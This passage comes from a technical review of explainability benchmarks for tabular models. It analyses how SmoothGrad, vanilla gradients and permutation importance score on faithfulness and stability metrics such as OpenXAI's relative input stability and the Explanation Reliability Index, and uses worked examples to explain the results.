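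Reynolds and Pan attribute the improvement to removing noise from the gradients, but if noisy gradients were the main problem, the vanilla gradient should have improved as well. The baseline is a more likely cause. They used the most common genotype of each variant as the baseline. A person with that genotype is at zero distance from the baseline, so the variant's score for that person is zero. Between 10% and 14% of people carried each planted dominant variant, so the other 86% to 90% contributed nothing to its score. Adding noise moves every copy of the input away from the baseline and makes these scores non-zero. Recall for dominant variants rose from about 0.40 to 0.99, the level the vanilla gradient had reached without noise, which fits this account.

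Part of the effect may be sampling error. For a person at the baseline, if the slope is the same at every noisy copy, the smoothed score is the slope multiplied by the average noise. That score would be zero with unlimited copies, but with few copies it is a random number proportional to the slope. Averaging absolute scores over thousands of people then ranks the features by slope. The experiment would need many more copies to rule this out.

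The study also compared ten networks trained with different random seeds. Adding noise to the vanilla gradient raised the typical variation in a variant's score, relative to its average, from 38% to 41%. For the other three methods, adding noise lowered it from about 45% to 43%. The vanilla gradient had the highest combined score for recall, precision and consistency.

Every method found all the additive variants but at most 21% of those that worked in pairs. A network may not have learned the weaker effects, so the explanations aren't necessarily at fault. A standard genetic analysis, which tests each variant separately with a linear model, found none of the pairs in its top 1%.

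### Permutation importance is missing

None of these six benchmarks tests permutation importance:

| Benchmark | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sithakoul and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Katakam | No | No | No |
| Pereira and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Reynolds and Pan | Yes | Yes | No |

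Feature ablation, which Pereira and colleagues tested, is the closest relative, but it explains one row and ignores the labels.

Most of the metrics score one row at a time, but permutation importance gives the same ranking for every row. In the running example, it always ranks feature 1 first, although feature 2 has the steeper slope in about 78% of rows. Permutation importance would therefore fail a test with very small noise on most rows, even though its ranking is correct for what it measures.

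Katakam's ROAR experiment and Reynolds and Pan's test with planted variants each use a single ranking of features for the whole dataset, so either could include permutation importance. Shuffling each column once would take half a million passes over the test set for Reynolds and Pan's half a million variants, but only 104 for Adult Income after encoding. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, and Chamma and colleagues, tested permutation importance against known answers in simulations with correlated features, but did not compare it with gradient methods.

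## Benchmarks of stability on tabular data

An attribution that matches the model is still of little use if it changes whenever someone recomputes it. Three things can change it. The input may differ slightly, as when a second blood test gives a slightly different reading. The method may draw new random numbers, as SmoothGrad does for its noisy copies and permutation importance does for its shuffles. Or someone may retrain the model on different rows or from different starting weights.

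The vanilla gradient involves no random draws, so two runs on the same row and model agree exactly. Permutation importance describes a whole dataset, so a small change to one row hardly affects it. A SmoothGrad score can change with the random draws, the row and the model. In the running example, f(x) = 0.5Φ(8x₁) + 0.5Φ(x₂), moving x₁ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises feature 1's exact SmoothGrad score at σ = 0.5 from 0.242 to 0.286, an increase of 18%, while its vanilla gradient becomes 18 times larger. Two SmoothGrad runs at the same input, with 500 noisy copies each, typically differ by 0.029.

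### Relative input stability

OpenXAI, the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, measures the first kind of stability with a ratio called relative input stability:

RIS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

Here e(x) is the list of scores for the row x, and x′ ranges over slightly shifted copies of x that get the same predicted class. The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, and ε_min is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. A ratio of 5 means a 1% change in the input can change the explanation by 5%. Despite the name, a lower value means a more stable explanation. Two related metrics replace the change in the input with the change in the network's first hidden layer (relative representation stability) or in its predicted probabilities (relative output stability).

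Dividing by e(x) makes methods with different units comparable, but it gives heavy weight to features with tiny scores. When x₁ moves from 0.5 to 0.45, feature 1's vanilla gradient rises from 0.0005 to 0.0024. In the metric, this is a change of more than 350%, although the score remains about 80 times smaller than feature 2's and the ranking is the same. The formula is also undefined when a feature's value is zero, as feature 2's is at the input (0.5, 0).

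### SmoothGrad's fall from first place

The first version of OpenXAI, from 2022, made SmoothGrad look very stable, but the 2024 revision reversed this result. The table shows the logarithm of relative representation stability for the neural networks in both versions. Lower values indicate greater stability.

| Dataset | Vanilla gradient, 2022 | SmoothGrad, 2022 | Vanilla gradient, 2024 | SmoothGrad, 2024 |
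|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 5.86 | −0.95 | 3.00 | 10.85 |
| Adult Income | 4.58 | −0.95 | 3.98 | 13.98 |
| COMPAS | 5.54 | −1.39 | 3.96 | 17.21 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 5.54 | −1.06 | 3.78 | 10.28 |
| German Credit | 4.44 | 6.17 | 3.06 | 11.47 |

In 2022 SmoothGrad won on every real dataset except German Credit. In 2024 it lost on all five by a wide margin.

The logistic regressions show the pattern in the 2024 results most clearly. These are the logarithms of relative input stability:

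| Method | New random draws? | Synthetic | German Credit | Adult Income | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | No | 1.17 | −0.78 | 2.61 | 1.49 |
| Vanilla gradient | No | 2.49 | −0.01 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Gradient times input | No | 2.50 | 0.47 | 3.79 | 2.41 |
| LIME | Yes | 9.10 | 9.59 | 11.35 | 10.64 |
| SHAP | Yes | 9.35 | 10.01 | 11.36 | 10.02 |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 9.69 | 8.87 | 11.41 | 11.39 |
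| Random scores | Yes | 11.58 | 12.84 | 12.95 | 13.11 |

If these are natural logarithms, SmoothGrad's score of 9.69 corresponds to a ratio of about 16,000, compared with 12 for the vanilla gradient. All the methods that draw random numbers score close to random explanations, and the rest score far below them.

Averaging gradients can't be the problem in itself, because OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients also averages them and was the most stable method. Its average log score over all the logistic regressions was 1.95, against 3.16 for the vanilla gradient. It takes its gradients at fixed points on a line instead of at random points.

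### What changed between the versions

Both versions used 500 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, but other settings changed. In 2022 the benchmark shifted numeric inputs by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05, flipped 3% of the discrete values, and used a SmoothGrad noise width of about 0.22. In 2024 the shift was about 0.00001 and the noise width was 0.1.

Random explanations show how much the shift matters. They are equally random in both versions, but their log instability on the HELOC network rose from 5.39 to 11.74. Instability divides the change in the explanation, which stayed about the same size, by the change in the input, which became thousands of times smaller.

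SmoothGrad's sign agreement with the logistic regression coefficients also rose, from 0.299 to 1.000 on COMPAS and from 0.606 to 1.000 on German Credit. The earlier values were probably lower because the 2022 version used absolute SmoothGrad scores. It built SmoothGrad from Captum's Saliency class, which returns absolute values by default, and the paper lists a setting that turns this off for the vanilla gradient but not for SmoothGrad. Absolute scores are positive in every row, so they agree in sign with the same coefficients every time, which is consistent with the standard error of zero reported for the 0.299.

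This would also explain an odd result on faithfulness. In 2022 SmoothGrad beat the vanilla gradient on the COMPAS prediction gap by 0.148 to 0.109, although both had a perfect rank correlation with the coefficients. A test that depends only on the ranking would score them equally, unless it sorted the vanilla gradient by its signed values, which puts strong negative slopes last. In 2024 both methods scored 0.058.

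### A shift too small for 500 copies

The most likely explanation for the reversal is that SmoothGrad drew fresh noise for each shifted row, but confirming this would require the benchmark's code. Although the 2024 paper gives a random seed of 0 for all methods, its SmoothGrad settings don't include one, and a seed set once at the start would still give every row different noise.

The running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose x₁ moves by a distance t and SmoothGrad draws new noise for the second row. The typical change in feature 1's score is

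√(L²t² + 2V/n)

where L is the slope of the exact SmoothGrad score (0.46 here), V is the variance of the gradient over the noisy copies (0.215) and n is the number of copies. The first term shrinks with the shift but the second doesn't. With 500 copies and a shift of 0.00001, the change is 0.029, almost all of it sampling error. Dividing by the shift gives a ratio of about 2,900, whereas the exact smoothed gradient gives about 0.5. Using the same 500 draws for both rows would also give about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.13.

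The next table shows these results as the logarithm of relative input stability. The calculation changes only feature 1 and uses only that feature's score, because feature 2's value is zero.

| Explanation | Shift of 0.05 | Shift of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| SmoothGrad, exact | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| SmoothGrad, 500 fresh copies | 0.4 | 8.7 |

SmoothGrad looks much more stable than the vanilla gradient at the larger shift and much less stable at the smaller one, although the model, the noise width and the number of copies are the same in both columns. The ranking reverses at a shift of about 0.004. At a shift of 0.00001, SmoothGrad would need roughly 70 million copies to match the vanilla gradient's stability.

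For the benchmark's logistic regressions, a short calculation rules out smoothing itself as the cause. The gradient for feature j is βⱼp(1 − p), so a shift in the input changes every feature's score by the same fraction, even after averaging over noise. That fraction is never larger than about the change in the logit. With d features, the ratio for either exact method is therefore at most about √d times the length of the vector of products βⱼxⱼ. The synthetic data has 20 features, so a ratio of 16,000 would need products of around 800 each. Because the inputs are between 0 and 1, the coefficients would have to be at least that large, which is implausible. The remaining explanations are sampling error and a mistake in the software.

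Sampling error may not fully explain the log score of 9.69. If the 20 feature values are around 0.5 and the noise moves the logit by about 0.3, fresh draws of 500 copies give a log score of about 6. Taking the maximum over several neighbours raises that somewhat, but reaching 9.69 would require steeper models, fewer copies or another source of randomness.

On the synthetic data, SmoothGrad's log input instability was 31.27, far worse than the 11.58 for random scores. The network was probably so confident that its probability gradient was close to zero at most noisy copies of the row. One copy that lands somewhere steeper can then multiply the average many times over, and dividing by a score near zero gives an enormous ratio. LIME, which also samples around the row, scored 21.11 on the same network, which supports this explanation.

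These results are consistent with the theorem that limits how fast a SmoothGrad explanation can change as the input changes, because the theorem covers only the average over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. An average over finitely many copies can change when the noise is redrawn, even if the input stays the same.

A fairer test would use the same noise for the original and shifted rows, and report the variation between seeds separately. The shift should also match a change that someone cares about, such as the measurement error of a blood test. BEExAI's sensitivity metric has the opposite problem, because its shifts are much too large.

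### A single index for reliability

Sengupta and colleagues propose an index that covers more kinds of change. They apply a small change, measure how far the explanation moves on average, and call this the drift Δ. The Explanation Reliability Index is

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

so an explanation that never moves scores 1. Different versions of the index use small input noise, a redundant column, a later checkpoint or a new training seed, a mild shift in the data, or the next step of a time series. Because it averages over changes instead of taking the worst one, a single unlucky neighbour has less influence than in OpenXAI's ratio.

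The drift is an absolute distance, so the index depends on the size of the attribution scores. When x₁ moves from 0.5 to 0.4, the vanilla gradient changes by 0.009, giving an index of 0.991, while exact SmoothGrad changes by 0.045, giving 0.957. The vanilla gradient rates higher on this index, although SmoothGrad rates much better on relative input stability for the same move. If the model's output were in percentage points, the two index values would be 0.53 and 0.18. The index is only meaningful for comparing methods after their attribution scores are put on a common scale.

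In the benchmark by Sengupta and colleagues, which consists mostly of time series and images, gradient and Shapley methods were often unstable. Measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information, did consistently better. Mutual information gives one number per feature for the whole dataset, so a small change to one row barely affects it. Permutation importance has the same advantage, and a list of scores that doesn't depend on the model at all would get a perfect 1 on their stability index. Sengupta and colleagues accept that the index is meant to complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them.

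### Retraining on different rows

For a global score, the more demanding test is to retrain the model. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) did this in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* on 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, with 71 to more than 50,000 rows each. They drew a random 70% of the rows, trained a model, ranked the features and repeated this 100 times. For methods that explain single rows, they summed the scores over the training rows.

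They compared the top ten features of each pair of rankings by average overlap. For two rankings A and B this is

AO = (1/k) Σ_d |A_d ∩ B_d| / d

where A_d is the set of the top d features in A, and d runs from 1 to k = 10. Identical lists score 1. If the first two features swap places and the rest stay the same, the score is 0.9.

Averaged over the datasets, random forests gave the most stable rankings, using either permutation importance or the forest's built-in scores. Shapley values and methods applied to neural networks were the least stable. No method was best on every dataset. The coefficients of a ridge-penalised logistic regression scored 0.806 on a dataset of gene activity in tumours but 0.224 on one of DNA measurements, although both datasets have more columns than rows.

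Gan and colleagues tested permutation importance on four kinds of model, including the same kind of network, but their main results don't compare it with the vanilla gradient. The faithfulness benchmarks lack this direct comparison too. The vanilla gradient is among the 20 methods they list (as "saliency maps"), but the main results cover only 13 and leave it out. The closest method they include is guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through the ReLUs. They didn't test SmoothGrad.

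The comparison also varies the model along with the explanation method. A forest averages many trees, so it changes less from one training set to the next. The classification networks trained for only two passes over the data, so they may have been far from converged. Permutation importance on a forest was more stable than guided backpropagation on a network, but this doesn't show that shuffling features is more stable than taking gradients.

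Several details of the design affect the scores:

- Two random 70% samples of one table share 70% of their rows on average, so the test understates how much a ranking would change with entirely new data.
- Random rankings of p features have an average overlap of 5.5/p, as long as p is at least ten. That is 0.42 for the wine dataset, with 13 features, but 0.10 for the spam dataset, with 57. Part of the higher stability on small tables is chance.
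- The researchers stopped any method that took over 12 hours for one repeat, so the averages for permutation importance and Shapley values omit some of the largest tables.
- The paper doesn't mention taking absolute values before adding up local scores. Shapley values average to zero over the rows they are compared with, so ranking features by signed sums would be close to random.

The most striking result is on the DNA dataset, where permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9 and every other method, including the forest's built-in importance, scored below 0.3. This result calls for particular caution because ties may have caused it. When a forest uses many correlated columns, shuffling one may not change any predicted class. The default settings score classifiers by accuracy, so most features would then get an importance of exactly zero, and software that breaks ties by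 column order would return nearly the same "top ten" each time. A loss based on probabilities would produce fewer exact ties.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to stability

Gan and colleagues also concluded that a model's accuracy is not associated with the stability of its explanations. When they compared methods on the same dataset, the relationship was significant for only two of the 13 classification datasets and two of the 13 regression datasets. When they compared datasets for the same method, it was never significant. On the wine data, accuracy was about 0.5 on their scale, but most methods had a stability of about 0.9.

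This is good evidence against using accuracy as a substitute for a stability test, but weaker evidence that accuracy and stability are unrelated. Each test for a single method used at most 13 datasets and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and in regression all the slopes appeared positive. Datasets also differ in how many features they have and how correlated those features are, which could easily hide a moderate effect.

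Similar predictions don't guarantee similar feature rankings. A linear support vector machine and a ridge-penalised logistic regression gave the same label for 91.7% of test rows, but the average overlap of their top ten features was 0.34. Both models are linear, so the low overlap comes from the Rashomon effect, not from a difference in explanation method.

### Starting weights and ensembles

Training a neural network twice on the same rows can produce two different networks, because training starts from random weights. Gradients are especially sensitive to such differences. Suppose the outputs of two trained networks differ only by 0.01 sin(50x₁). The outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the vanilla gradients can differ by as much as 0.5.

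If two continuous models differ by at most ε everywhere, the covariance formula implies that their exact SmoothGrad scores differ by at most 0.80ε/σ, which is 0.016 when ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5. The vanilla gradient has no such guarantee. Permutation importance under squared loss has a similar limit of 4ε. Both limits require the models to be within ε of each other on the noisy or shuffled rows as well as the real ones, and networks trained on correlated columns often are not.

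The theoretical advantage does not always appear in real networks. In Reynolds and Pan's study of genetic variants, adding noise to the vanilla gradient slightly increased the variation between networks trained with different seeds, though sampling error may have contributed.

Another remedy, which Paillard and colleagues recommend, is to train several models and explain the ensemble. If the ensemble's output is the mean of its members' outputs, its gradient is exactly the mean of their gradients, so averaging the separate explanations gives the same result. The same is true of SmoothGrad with enough noisy copies of the input, and of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline.

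When features are correlated, averaging the explanations of several models can give a different permutation importance from explaining the averaged model. The useless column in the earlier example scored 0.018 with weights of either (0.9, 0.1) or (1.1, −0.1), so the average of the two scores is also 0.018. Averaging the models gives weights of (1, 0), which reduces the column's score to zero. Similarly, its mean absolute gradient is 0.1 when the explanations are averaged and zero for the averaged model.

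Real errors don't cancel this neatly. If the errors in the weights are independent from one model to the next, averaging ten models reduces the useless column's expected score to a tenth, while averaging ten explanations doesn't reduce it. Networks trained on the same rows share the errors that come from those rows, and an ensemble reduces only the errors that differ between its members.
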